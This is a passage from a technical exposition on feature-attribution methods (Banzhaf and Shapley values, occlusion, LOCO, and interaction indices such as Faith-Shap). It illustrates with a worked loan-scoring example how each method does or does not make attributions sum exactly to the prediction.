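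Rescaling breaks linearity in the loan model. If an analyst rescales 10I + 20H + 6A and 12IHC separately, the common factors are 1 and 4/3. The summed attributions are then 14 for I, 24 for H, 4 for C and 6 for A, which differ from the rescaled attributions for the whole score. A lender who combines two models therefore cannot add their rescaled attributions to get those of the combined model.

This calculation also shows how to return the missing points to the right features. Multiplying each interaction term's Banzhaf shares by that term's own factor, $2^{k-1}/k$, produces the Shapley values. But an analyst who knows every interaction term could have calculated the Shapley values directly.

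Adding an equal amount only to features that have some effect would give the favourite colour zero, but account age would still get 6.75, and the rule would break linearity instead.

Both kinds of rescaling also break 2-efficiency. When the lender merges income and history into one feature, the Banzhaf values need no rescaling, and the merged feature gets 36. The rescaled attributions for separate income and history features sum to 38.4 after multiplying by a common factor, and to 37.5 after adding an equal amount to each feature.

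Rescaling doesn't help if only the ranking matters, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. Adding the same amount to every attribution also preserves the order, but it can change signs. Suppose the lender deducts half a point for a recent change of address. With five features, adding 0.6 to each attribution turns this feature's −0.5 into +0.1, so a feature that lowered the score appears to have raised it.

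### When the common factor fails

The loan example is a mild case because all the effects are positive and the factor is close to 1. Rescaling can cause much bigger problems when effects have different signs.

Multiplying Banzhaf values by a common factor cannot restore the sum for a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three features are present, and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature raises the output by 1 for half of the sets of other features and lowers it by 1 for the other half, so every Banzhaf value is zero. The output with all features present is 1 higher than with none, so the factor would have to be 1/0, which is undefined. Adding the same amount to each value restores the sum and gives every feature 1/3, which is also its Shapley value.

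That agreement holds for every game with three features. Only the three-feature term can leave a discrepancy in the sum, and dividing that discrepancy equally changes each feature's share of the term from 1/4 to 1/3. With four or more features, equal division can also change the values of features outside the interaction, as it does for account age.

The factor can also be negative. Take the game

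$$v = -3a - 3b - c + 8abc.$$

The gap is 1, and the Banzhaf values of a, b and c are −1, −1 and 1, which sum to −1. The rescaling factor is therefore 1/(−1) = −1. Multiplying by it reverses every sign, giving attributions of 1, 1 and −1, which have the correct total.

Near the point where the Banzhaf sum crosses zero, small changes in the model have enormous effects:

| Coefficient of abc | Gap | Banzhaf values (a, b, c) | Factor | Rescaled values (a, b, c) |
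|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 2.2 | −0.7, −0.7, 1.3 | −22 | 15.4, 15.4, −28.6 |
| 9.6 | 2.6 | −0.6, −0.6, 1.4 | 13 | −7.8, −7.8, 18.2 |

No Banzhaf value changes by more than 0.1 between the two rows.

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, found the same problems when they rescaled the effect of adding each feature alone to the baseline. In one example, the separate effects are 10 and −9, which sum to 1, but the gap between the prediction and the baseline is 15. Both effects are therefore multiplied by 15, giving attributions of 150 and −135. They designed a variant that prevents reversals of order, but in tests on models of house prices, both versions still deviated widely and erratically from Shapley values.

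Even if every effect is positive, rescaling can assign the missing points to the wrong features. Suppose a model adds 6 points for account age and 12 points when ten other features are all present. Account age has a Banzhaf value of 6, and each of the other ten has a value of about 0.02. Multiplying these values by about 2.9 brings their sum to the required 18, but gives account age 17.3 points and the other ten features only 0.7 together. Adding the same amount to every value instead gives account age 7.1 points and each of the others 1.1, much closer to the Shapley values of 6 and 1.2.

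### Axioms for the rescaled value, and a weaker requirement

Game theorists call Banzhaf values multiplied by a common factor to restore the sum normalized Banzhaf values. This rescaling is much safer in voting games, where an extra vote in favour never turns a win into a loss. No Banzhaf value is then negative, so the sum is positive whenever the full group wins.

van der Laan and van den Brink (1998), in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*, note that the rescaled value loses some of the axioms behind the ordinary Banzhaf value. They introduce new axioms that single it out, and give a similar set for the Shapley value. The rescaled value is therefore not just an ad hoc repair.

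A feature's proportions of the Banzhaf total can still be combined across parts of a model, even though rescaling loses linearity and the rescaled points cannot be combined. Income has 10/36 of the Banzhaf total in the part of the loan score with separate effects, and 1/3 in the joint term. Averaging these fractions with weights of 36 and 9, the two Banzhaf totals, gives 13/45, income's share in the full model.

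But a set of axioms justifies a rule only to people who find the axioms reasonable for their purpose. Karczmarz and colleagues cite the game theorist Annick Laruelle's view that axioms alone cannot determine which power index to use. The normalized value may suit someone who wants each voter's percentage of total power. For the loan applicant, it still gives account age 6.4 points, which is inaccurate as a measure of that feature's effect whatever axioms the value satisfies.

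Explainability researchers have borrowed the idea. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) considers CF-Freq, a method that scores features using counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that lead to a different decision. CF-Freq scores can sum to more or less than 1, so the paper proposes a normalized version and cites the normalized Banzhaf value as a precedent. The paper reserves the term "feature attributions" for scores with an exact sum, but this is a choice of definition and gives no independent reason to rescale.

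Other researchers have relaxed the requirement instead. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, use a property called γ-efficiency, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Biradar and colleagues. Scores are γ-efficient if they sum to some number γ, which may depend on the model and the input. For the loan applicant's Banzhaf values, γ is 45.

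Any list of numbers sums to something, so this rules out nothing unless there is a formula for γ. Huang and colleagues derive one for their own Banzhaf-based scores, which measure how well each feature helps exclude adversarial examples (inputs with only a few changes that alter the prediction). The formula uses the same $1/2^{k-1}$ shares.

An auditor could use such a formula to check a total, but this would take more computation than the check for Shapley values. The auditor needs two runs of the model to confirm that the loan's Shapley values should sum to 48, but confirming the Banzhaf total of 45 without adding up the attributions requires knowing the interaction terms or running the model on many sets of features.

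### Correcting estimates of Shapley values

Adding the same amount to every attribution is much easier to defend when the attributions are estimates of Shapley values. The true values must sum to the output gap, so if the estimates don't, at least one of them is wrong.

*FastSHAP* (2021), a method that trains a neural network to estimate Shapley values quickly, uses this information in its output layer. It finds the numbers closest to the original estimates among all those with the correct sum:

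$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i (\phi_i - \hat{\phi}_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$$

Here $\hat{\phi}_i$ is the original estimate. The solution divides the discrepancy equally among the features, a step known as additive efficient normalization.

The FastSHAP paper proves that spreading the discrepancy in the sum equally across the features brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values. This is like moving from a point above a floor straight down to the floor, which reduces the distance to every object on it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total squared error falls by the squared discrepancy divided by the number of features.

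Suppose an estimator produces 13, 23, 3 and 6 for the loan applicant's Shapley values of 14, 24, 4 and 6. The correction adds 0.75 to each estimate, which reduces the total squared error from 3 to 0.75. The estimate for account age gets worse, moving from the correct value of 6 to 6.75, because the guarantee applies to the combined error and not to each attribution.

The numbers and the addition are the same as in the rescaling of Banzhaf values. The addition helps an analyst who wants Shapley values, because it moves the numbers closer to them. For an analyst who wants Banzhaf values, it makes all four numbers wrong when they had been exact.

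Multiplying the estimates by a common factor has no comparable guarantee. In the sign-reversal example, the Shapley values are −1/3, −1/3 and 5/3. If they are estimated as −1, −1 and 1, multiplying by the factor of −1 raises the total squared error from 1.3 to 10.7, while adding 2/3 to each estimate reduces it to zero.

Because of efficiency, two model runs are enough to compute what Shapley estimates should sum to. The correct sum for Banzhaf estimates can't be computed as easily. Someone who adjusts Shapley estimates to match the known sum should record the discrepancy first, because the adjustment removes a visible sign of error.

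### A cheaper rule with an exact sum

Hiraki and colleagues propose a new rule, ESENSC (also known as ESENSC_rev2), that produces the exact sum by design. It belongs to the equal-surplus family, which gives each feature a preliminary score and divides the remainder equally. For $n$ features, it needs at most $2n + 2$ runs of the removal game, one for each set containing no features, one feature, all but one, or all of them. With 20 features, that is 42 sets instead of more than a million.

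The rule works in three steps:

1. For each feature, average its effect when it joins the baseline alone and its effect when it joins all the other features.
2. Subtract the sum of these averages from the output gap.
3. Divide the remainder equally among the features that had a nonzero effect in at least one of the two measurements.

| | Income | History | Collateral | Account age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
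| Alone with the baseline | 10 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| With all other features present | 22 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Average | 16 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| ESENSC | 14.5 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 48 |

The averages count the joint effect one and a half times, so the rule subtracts 6 points, 1.5 from each feature. Account age gets 4.5 points although it always adds 6. This error is larger than those from either rescaling of the Banzhaf values.

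The third step gives a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, such as favourite colour. A simpler version divides the remainder among all the features, which would give favourite colour −1.2 points. Choosing between them involves the same trade-off as choosing between the two kinds of rescaling, because the simpler version keeps linearity but breaks the null-player axiom, while ESENSC keeps the axiom but breaks linearity.

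The rule protects a feature only if the model ignores it completely. Suppose the model adds 0.001 points for favourite colour. The colour now qualifies for a share of the remainder, so its attribution falls from 0 to about −1.2, even though its effect is slightly positive. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can jump when the set of qualifying features changes. Such cases may not be rare, because trained models often respond a little to irrelevant inputs.

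The rule can also miss features that matter. A lender might add 12 points for collateral if the applicant has a high income and no guarantor. For an applicant with collateral, a high income and a guarantor, collateral has no effect by itself or when the other two are present, so ESENSC gives it zero. Its Shapley value is 2, because it raises the score when high income is present and the guarantor is absent.

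Hiraki and colleagues prove that, with four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Besides efficiency and the null-player axiom, these are:

- Pairwise interaction splitting: if no interaction involves more than two features, each pair shares its joint effect equally. ESENSC then equals the Shapley value.
- Restricted differential marginality: if the difference between two features' contributions stays the same from one game to another, so does the difference between their attributions, provided both features qualify for the remainder and the qualifying set does not change.
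- Information parsimony: the rule may depend on the values of at most $2n + 2$ sets.

The Shapley value satisfies the first four and fails only information parsimony, which limits computation. The theorem therefore supports ESENSC as a substitute that takes less computation, but gives no reason to prefer it when exact Shapley values are practical to compute.

In experiments on neural networks and boosted trees trained to predict Californian house prices, ESENSC stayed close to exact Shapley values in both size and ranking, and was often closer than common sampling methods. The researchers could make this comparison only for up to 16 features. They went beyond the eight real features by adding random noise, which is unlikely to create many large interactions. They caution that ESENSC may underrepresent interactions that appear only in sets of intermediate size, which it does not use.

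## Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion removes one feature from the full input, runs the model again and reports how far the output falls:

$$\gamma_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing one feature at a time takes only $n+1$ runs of the model for $n$ features, but noise in any run directly affects the attributions. For the loan applicant, the attributions of 22, 32, 12 and 6 sum to 72, which is more than the output gap of 48.

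Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used the idea in 2014 to see which parts of an image a classifier relied on. They covered one part at a time with a grey patch and plotted the probability of the correct class against the patch's position, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues describe in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In 2017 Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the fixed patch with an average over possible contents, which they could estimate because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. According to Ancona and colleagues, this method can take hours for a single image and is only marginally better than using a fixed baseline.

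The attributions also depend on the size of the patch. In one of their examples, the attributions concentrate on the main subject only when the patches are large. Covering a small piece of an object may barely change the prediction if the rest of the object is still visible.

### Counting a joint effect once for every feature

The output gap is the sum of all the interaction terms $d(T)$, if each feature's separate effect counts as a term with one feature. Removing feature $i$ deletes every term that includes $i$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Therefore

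$$\gamma_i = \sum_{T \ni i} d(T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \gamma_i = \sum_T |T|\, d(T).$$

A term with $k$ features appears in $k$ attributions, so the sum includes it $k$ times. In the loan example, the separate effects contribute 36 points and the joint term contributes 3 × 12, for a total of 72. The occlusion sum includes a ten-feature term ten times, while the Banzhaf sum includes only about 2% of it.

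The overcount is easiest to see when the output depends on having every feature. Naudot and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets an attribution of 1 and the attributions sum to 3. Each attribution correctly describes the effect of removing one feature, just as attributable fractions in epidemiology can each be correct and still total more than 100%.

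Negative interaction terms can make the sum too small. For example, a lender might add 12 points if an applicant has collateral, a guarantor, or both. An applicant with both still gets the 12 points after losing either one, so occlusion gives zero to each. The attributions sum to zero, even though the applicant's score includes the 12 points.

This second error is more dangerous for a reader who wants to know which features matter, because zeros hide relevant features, while an overcount only exaggerates their role. Someone who removed both features because each scored zero would lose all 12 points.

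Removing collateral and the guarantor together would reveal the effect. But an analyst has to know which groups to try, and even 20 features form 190 pairs. In an image, covering a large patch removes many neighbouring pixels at once, which solves the same problem when the redundant pixels are close together.

### Principles for judging occlusion

Naudot and colleagues call occlusion the "counterfactual" index and define three principles that bear on it:

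- Quantitative counterfactuality: each attribution equals the drop in output on removing that feature from the full input.
- Counterfactuality: each attribution has the same sign as that drop, and is zero if the output does not change.
- Success: at least one feature gets a nonzero attribution, unless $v$ is zero for every set of features.

Some of their results hold only for monotone games, in which adding features never lowers the output, or strictly monotone games, in which adding features always raises it.

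| Principle | Occlusion | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No | Yes | No |
| Quantitative counterfactuality | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactuality | Yes | If strictly monotone | If strictly monotone |
| Success | If strictly monotone | If monotone | If monotone |

All three methods satisfy the symmetry and null-player axioms. The game with collateral and a guarantor is monotone but not strictly monotone, because adding one feature when the other is already present doesn't change the score. Its Shapley values of 6 and 6 satisfy success but not counterfactuality, because removing either feature alone doesn't change the score either.

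Averaging can also hide an effect that occlusion finds. In another example from Naudot and colleagues, a model outputs 1 when one or two of its three features are present, and 0 when none or all of them are. Removing any feature from the full input raises the output to 1, so occlusion gives each feature −1. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are all zero because the positive and negative effects cancel.

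The output gap in that example is also zero. When the gap is nonzero, efficiency guarantees that at least one feature gets a nonzero attribution. Occlusion doesn't guarantee this, as the guarantor example shows, and neither do Banzhaf values, which are all zero for the model that detects an odd number of features.

Quantitative counterfactuality restates the definition of occlusion, and Naudot and colleagues describe occlusion's success on it as mostly a sanity check. The table should therefore not be read as a ranking of methods.

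### Why no method can meet both requirements

Suppose every attribution must equal the drop on removal. The game then fixes all the attributions, and nothing remains to adjust. Their sum exceeds the output gap by

$$\sum_i \gamma_i - v(N) = \sum_T (|T| - 1)\, d(T).$$

Separate effects drop out of this formula because $|T| - 1$ is zero for them. The attributions sum to the gap only if the remaining terms cancel. For example, a model with two features might output 1 only when both are present. Removing either one then lowers the output by 1, so each attribution must be 1, but an exact sum requires them to total 1. Therefore, no method can satisfy both requirements in every game.

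The terms do cancel in some models with interactions. If the lender also deducted 24 points whenever history and account age both had the applicant's values, the gap would be 24. Occlusion would give income 22, history 8, collateral 12 and account age −18, which also sum to 24. This is a coincidence, and with a deduction of 23 points the sum would not equal the gap.

The conflict remains even if attributions only need to have the right signs. In the example with collateral and a guarantor, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so counterfactuality requires both attributions to be zero, but efficiency requires them to sum to 12. Counterfactuality also conflicts with success in this example.

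Rescaling the attributions does not help either. Multiplying the loan applicant's occlusion attributions by 48/72 gives income 14.67 points, history 21.33, collateral 8 and account age 4. These add up to the correct total, but none of them is the effect of removing a feature, and account age gets 4 points even though its effect is always 6. In the guarantor example, both attributions are zero, so no scaling factor can make them sum to 12.

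### What an applicant asks and what an accountant asks

A rejected applicant typically wants to know whether they would have passed if one thing had been different, and removing one feature at a time is suited to that question. Attributions that sum exactly are more useful to an accountant who wants to know how the difference between two scores breaks down.

Consider again the applicant who scores 626 when the lender requires 630, and who differs from the successful applicant with 648 only in income and collateral. With the successful applicant as the baseline, the two methods give:

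| | Income | Collateral | Sum | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −10 | 0 | −10 | −22 |
| Shapley | −16 | −6 | −22 | −22 |

The applicant can learn from occlusion that the successful applicant's income would be enough to pass and that the collateral alone would not help. The accountant, however, would find 12 of the 22 points missing from occlusion's breakdown and would need an efficient method, such as Shapley values, whose attributions sum to all 22.

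Occlusion can also fail the applicant. If the lender required 640 points, neither change alone would be enough, but both together would bring the score to 648. When the output is the decision itself, occlusion gives both features zero, because either shortfall is enough for a refusal. The lender still has to state its reasons, and the zeros don't identify any. Shapley values give each feature −1/2, which shows that both are involved but not that the applicant would have to change both. The lender must test the combination to find that out.

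Naudot and colleagues similarly suggest that occlusion may be appropriate when people will use the attributions to make direct decisions about individual features, and that Shapley or Banzhaf values may be more informative about how features contribute across many combinations.

### Removing several features at once

Between removing one feature and removing all of them lie many intermediate cases. Ancona and colleagues cover them with a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions of those features sum to the change in output on removing the whole set:

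$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus S) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

When $n$ is 1, this is quantitative counterfactuality, which occlusion satisfies by definition. When $n$ is the total number of features, it is efficiency, which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy.

The loan model shows what happens in between. Removing income and history together lowers the score by 42 points, but their occlusion attributions sum to 54 and their Shapley values to 38. The next table gives the average size of such errors, in points, over all sets of each size:

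| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| Shapley or Integrated Gradients | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 6.75 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 3 |

Occlusion is best for a single feature, equals Shapley values for two and is much worse for more than two. Banzhaf values do worse than Shapley values for any number of features, even though they give the best linear fit over all 16 combinations. That fit predicts 642 for the full application, but this comparison starts from the actual score of 648.

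Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. This is because Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal the drop in the model's output when that feature is removed. Sensitivity-2 then requires the drop from removing any two features to equal the sum of their separate drops, which fails when the features interact.

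Occlusion requires only an additive model, not a linear one, so income could have a curved effect on the score as long as that effect did not depend on other features. Linearity matters for methods such as gradient × input, which multiplies the model's slope at the input by the feature's value and so can give the wrong attribution when the effect is curved.

They also compared occlusion with Integrated Gradients on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, while occlusion did not. They then set pixels to the baseline value one at a time, starting with each method's highest attributions. The network's output changed faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with Integrated Gradients' ranking.

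They attribute this to many pixels in the middle mattering together, although each matters little alone. This fits the pattern in the loan table, but it comes from one image. The choice of baseline may also have affected the result. The pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen strokes, so setting a background pixel to zero turned it grey instead of leaving it blank.

A broader test covered image classifiers of different sizes and two models that judge film reviews. For each of about a thousand inputs per data set, the researchers drew 100 random sets of features at each set size. They calculated the correlation between the sum of a set's attributions and the change in output when that set was removed. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation was highest for single features and fell steadily as the sets grew. The researchers recommend occlusion for finding the few most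 important features, and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for capturing interactions between features. On a very shallow film-review network, all the methods agreed and the correlations were close to perfect at almost every set size, because the network was nearly linear.

These correlations provide little evidence about whether the exact sum matters. A correlation stays the same if all the attributions are multiplied by a positive factor. It also stays the same if the same amount is added to each one, because every set in a given comparison has the same number of features. Either change could therefore create or destroy an exact sum without affecting the results. The experiment shows that occlusion and Integrated Gradients capture different patterns, but it doesn't show that efficiency is responsible for the difference.

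### Leaving out a variable and refitting the model

Statisticians use a similar method, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), to measure how important a feature is across a whole population. LOCO compares the prediction error with and without the feature:

$$\psi_j = E\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $\mu$ is the best prediction from all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without feature $j$. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that in practice an analyst refits the model without the feature, whereas SHAP keeps the fitted model fixed.

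Refitting introduces another kind of redundancy, between features that carry the same information. Suppose a lender's model gives 12 points for collateral and none for a guarantor, but every past applicant with one also had the other. Occlusion with baseline values gives collateral 12 points, because the fixed model depends on it. LOCO gives collateral zero, because a refitted model can use the guarantor field instead. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains low LOCO scores for correlated features in the same way.

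In *Feature Importance*, Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman compare LOCO with Shapley values that divide up predictive accuracy. Each such Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values over models with different sets of features. They consider a linear model in four cases. With ten features, each with a variance of 1, and coefficients of either 0 or 1, the importance of the first feature is:

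| Features with a coefficient of 1 | Relation between features | LOCO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | Identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| All except the first | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All except the first | Identical | 0 | 8.1 |

The paper's formula for the last case would give a Shapley value of 100, but this is a mistake because it violates efficiency. The outcome's predictable variance is 9² = 81, and ten identical features must share it equally, so each should get 8.1.

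LOCO gives identical features a value of zero, which is correct in the sense that dropping any one of them does not reduce accuracy. Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will wrongly conclude from a zero that the prediction does not depend on the feature. Shapley values avoid these zeros but can give a large value to a feature whose coefficient is zero, so making attributions sum exactly to the prediction does not solve the problem of correlated features.

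They also question efficiency directly, because they see no reason to expect the importance of interacting features to add up. They object to averaging over every possible set of features too, since most of the resulting models predict poorly. They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this equals the feature's squared coefficient, or 0/0 if the other features predict the feature perfectly.

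In their simulations, this version usually did better than Shapley values. But they judged the measures partly by their own axioms, one of which makes the squared coefficient the correct importance in a linear model. They acknowledge that this is debatable, and Shapley values are not designed to recover the squared coefficient.

The sum of LOCO values behaves similarly to the sum of occlusion values. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that when features are independent, the sum counts the variance from each interaction once for every feature in it. For the product of two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, each LOCO value is 1, so the sum is 2, but the total variance is 1. Variances cannot be negative, so nothing can cancel the overcount, and the sum equals the total variance only for additive models. When features are dependent, the sum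 can instead be too small, because identical features all get zero.

Du and colleagues argue that how to treat shared information depends on the purpose. A lender deciding which data to stop collecting can use LOCO, which treats a duplicate as redundant. A lender investigating which fields carry a signal needs a measure that gives duplicates nonzero scores. In their example with two identical features, their own measure gives each one the entire predictable variance, so the total is twice the amount to explain. Shapley values would give each feature half. Du and colleagues caution that the doubled total means only that both features carry the same signal, not that the model needs both.

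## Keeping the sum by reporting interactions separately

An explanation can also list the terms of the loan score. The applicant gets 10 points for income, 20 for credit history, 6 for account age, and 12 for having income, history and collateral together. These four numbers sum to 48, and the explanation doesn't divide the joint 12 points among the three features.

The list also shows the effect of removing features, which the applicant asked about. The score falls by the sum of all terms that include a removed feature. The list also distinguishes the original model from the second lender's rule, which has no joint term because it uses the Shapley values as fixed points.

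The list does not give one number for collateral. A lender who has to name the main reasons for a decision must still decide where to rank a joint term.

### The number of terms

Four features form 15 sets, counting single features, and only four of them have a nonzero term in the loan score. Thirty features form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion sets in all. A complete list of terms has as many numbers as the removal game has values, so it is no shorter unless most of the terms are zero and can be left out.

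Even a complete list for a simple model can be hard to read. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* discusses majority votes, which follow the same rule as a lender who approves anyone passing at least two of three checks. For an applicant who passes all three, each single check has a term of 0, each pair has a term of 1, and the three together have a term of −2. These sum to the gap of 1, but few readers would guess the rule from them. With five checks and a pass mark of three, the list has 16 nonzero terms: ten equal to 1, five equal to −3 and one equal to 6.

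Explanations therefore usually have a maximum order, which is the largest number of features that can share one attribution. An explanation of order 2 has numbers only for single features and pairs. The loan's joint term involves three features, so an order-2 explanation has no number for it.

The null-player, symmetry, linearity and efficiency axioms extend to sets of features, but Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that they no longer determine a unique rule above order 1. Each method therefore needs a further principle to decide how to handle the terms for larger sets.

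### Two ways to keep the sum with pairs

Shapley-Taylor, the method in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, assigns all terms larger than the highest reported order to that order. In an order-2 explanation, each single feature gets only its effect when added alone to the baseline. For each pair, the method averages the joint effect over all orders of adding the features, measuring it each time given the features that came before both. Income and collateral have a joint effect of 12 if history came before both, and 0 otherwise. History comes first in a third of the orders, so the pair gets 4 points. In general, if $k$ is the highest reported order, the method splits a larger term with $t$ features equally among the $\binom{t}{k}$ sets of $k$ features inside it.

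Faith-Shap, the method of Tsai and colleagues, instead looks for the reported numbers that best reproduce the whole removal game. Writing $\mathcal{E}_T$ for the number given to set $T$, it solves

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} \sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big[v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} \mathcal{E}_T\Big]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{|T| \le k} \mathcal{E}_T = v(N).$$

The sums run over nonempty sets. The weights $\mu(S)$ depend only on the size of $S$ and are the ones that produce Shapley values at order 1. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other fit of this kind satisfies all four extended axioms.

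For the loan's joint term, suppose the fit gives $a$ points to each of the three features and $b$ to each pair. The exact sum requires $3a + 3b = 12$, so $b = 4 - a$. The fit predicts $a$ when one of the three features is present and $2a + b = a + 4$ when two are. The true value is 0 in both cases, and the two cases have equal weight, so the fit minimises $a^2 + (a+4)^2$, which gives $a = -2$ and $b = 6$.

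Adding the separate effects gives these order-2 explanations:

| Method | Income | History | Collateral | Account age | Each pair of I, H and C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 10 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
| Faith-Shap | 8 | 18 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 48 |

Both sums are exact, but the numbers imply different effects for collateral:

| | Add collateral to the baseline | Remove collateral from the full application |
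|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +4 | −4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | −8 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −2 | −10 |
| Actual model | 0 | −12 |

Including pairwise interactions brings the second prediction much closer to the true value. Faith-Shap does better on the full application but gives collateral a negative individual effect, although collateral never lowers the score. Shapley-Taylor avoids this because it measures individual effects directly from the baseline.

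Tsai and colleagues see this reliance on the baseline as a weakness. In one of their examples, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 unit of output, and each pair loses 0.2 units through poor cooperation. The full team's output is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, although every team of 2 to 10 people produces something. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the actual effects of 1 and −0.2. Both explanations sum exactly to the full team's output, so the sum can't be used to judge which describes the team better.

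### Interactions that need not add up

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give up the exact sum. They recommend the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages a set's joint effect over all combinations of the other features, with equal weight on each. Income and collateral have a joint effect of 12 in the half of the combinations that include history, so their index is 6. (A similar example in the paper gives a pair the whole coefficient, but the paper's own formula gives half.)

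For the loan applicant, the index gives the four single features their Banzhaf values of 13, 23, 3 and 6. It gives 6 to each pair among income, history and collateral, and 12 to the three together. The singles and pairs sum to 63, and the triple brings the total to 75. These numbers are not parts of a whole, because the 12 joint points affect seven of them.

In return, the index extends 2-efficiency to interactions. If the lender merges income and history into one financial record, the record's interaction with collateral is 12, the sum of the two separate interactions of 6. Shapley-Taylor also gives 12 after the merger, but its separate interactions are 4 each and sum to only 8. Faith-Shap's interactions add up in this example, but they would not for a four-feature term.

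Patel and colleagues tested this property on a random forest that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The data record education twice, once as a category and once as a number. For one person, the Shapley interaction index, an older measure, gave the two fields interactions of −0.068 and 0.050 with marital status, which sum to −0.018. After the researchers merged the fields, the index gave an interaction of −0.077. With the Banzhaf index, the merged field's interaction matched the sum of the separate ones.

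The index also gives the highest-order coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the removal game when all combinations are weighted equally, just as Banzhaf values give the slopes of the best linear fit. Tsai and colleagues call the full set of coefficients Faith-Banzhaf. For the loan at order 2, the polynomial has a constant term of 601.5, coefficients of 7, 17, −3 and 6 for the single features, and a coefficient of 6 for each pair. Its average squared error over the 16 combinations is 2.25, compared with 3 for Faith-Shap and 6 for Shapley-Taylor. With single features only, the exact constraint raised the error from 9 to almost 30, so it increases the error much less when the explanation includes pairs.

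### From Shapley values to the full list

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define n-Shapley values, a sequence of explanations that runs from ordinary Shapley values at order 1, with one number per feature, to the complete list of interaction terms at the highest order. The values at every order sum exactly to the model's prediction.

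For example, the loan applicant's collateral has a Shapley value of 4, and the Shapley interaction index assigns 6 to its pair with income and 6 to its pair with history. At order 2, the method subtracts half of each pair's value from both features in the pair, which leaves collateral with 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. At order 3, it assigns the full 12 to the joint term for all three features. It then subtracts half of this from each pair, leaving 0, and adds a sixth of it to each feature, which brings collateral to −2 + 2 = 0. Income and history return to 10 and 20 in the same way.

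At order 2 these numbers equal Faith-Shap's, but only because the loan example has no interaction among four or more features. SHAP's pairwise interaction values are the order-2 case, so a feature's "main effect" includes corrections for any larger interactions.

The other end of the sequence is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up functions of single features. Each function can be curved, and a GAM of order $n$ may also include functions of up to $n$ features together. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap explanations of order $n$ all recover the terms of a GAM of order $n$. All three methods therefore give 10, 20, 6 and a joint 12 for the loan score at order 3.

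They tested the simplest case by training a GAM without interactions on census data about commuting. When they plotted one feature's Kernel SHAP values against its actual values, the points lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, ordinary Shapley values were scattered because they included parts of interactions with other features. The scatter shrank as the order increased.

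To measure how much a model depends on interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg average the number of features per term, weighting each term by its absolute size. For the loan applicant this gives (10 + 20 + 6 + 3 × 12)/48 = 1.5 features per point. To compare models, they average this measure over many inputs. Across four data sets, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a high degree of interaction but tended to predict less accurately than the GAM, so a long list of interactions can describe complexity that doesn't improve accuracy.

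Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate when the removal game averages over data. In a test with a checkerboard pattern, the researchers could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely given enough samples. They could detect a seven-feature interaction but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. Using too few samples produced false interactions among smaller sets of features.

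### What counts as an interaction

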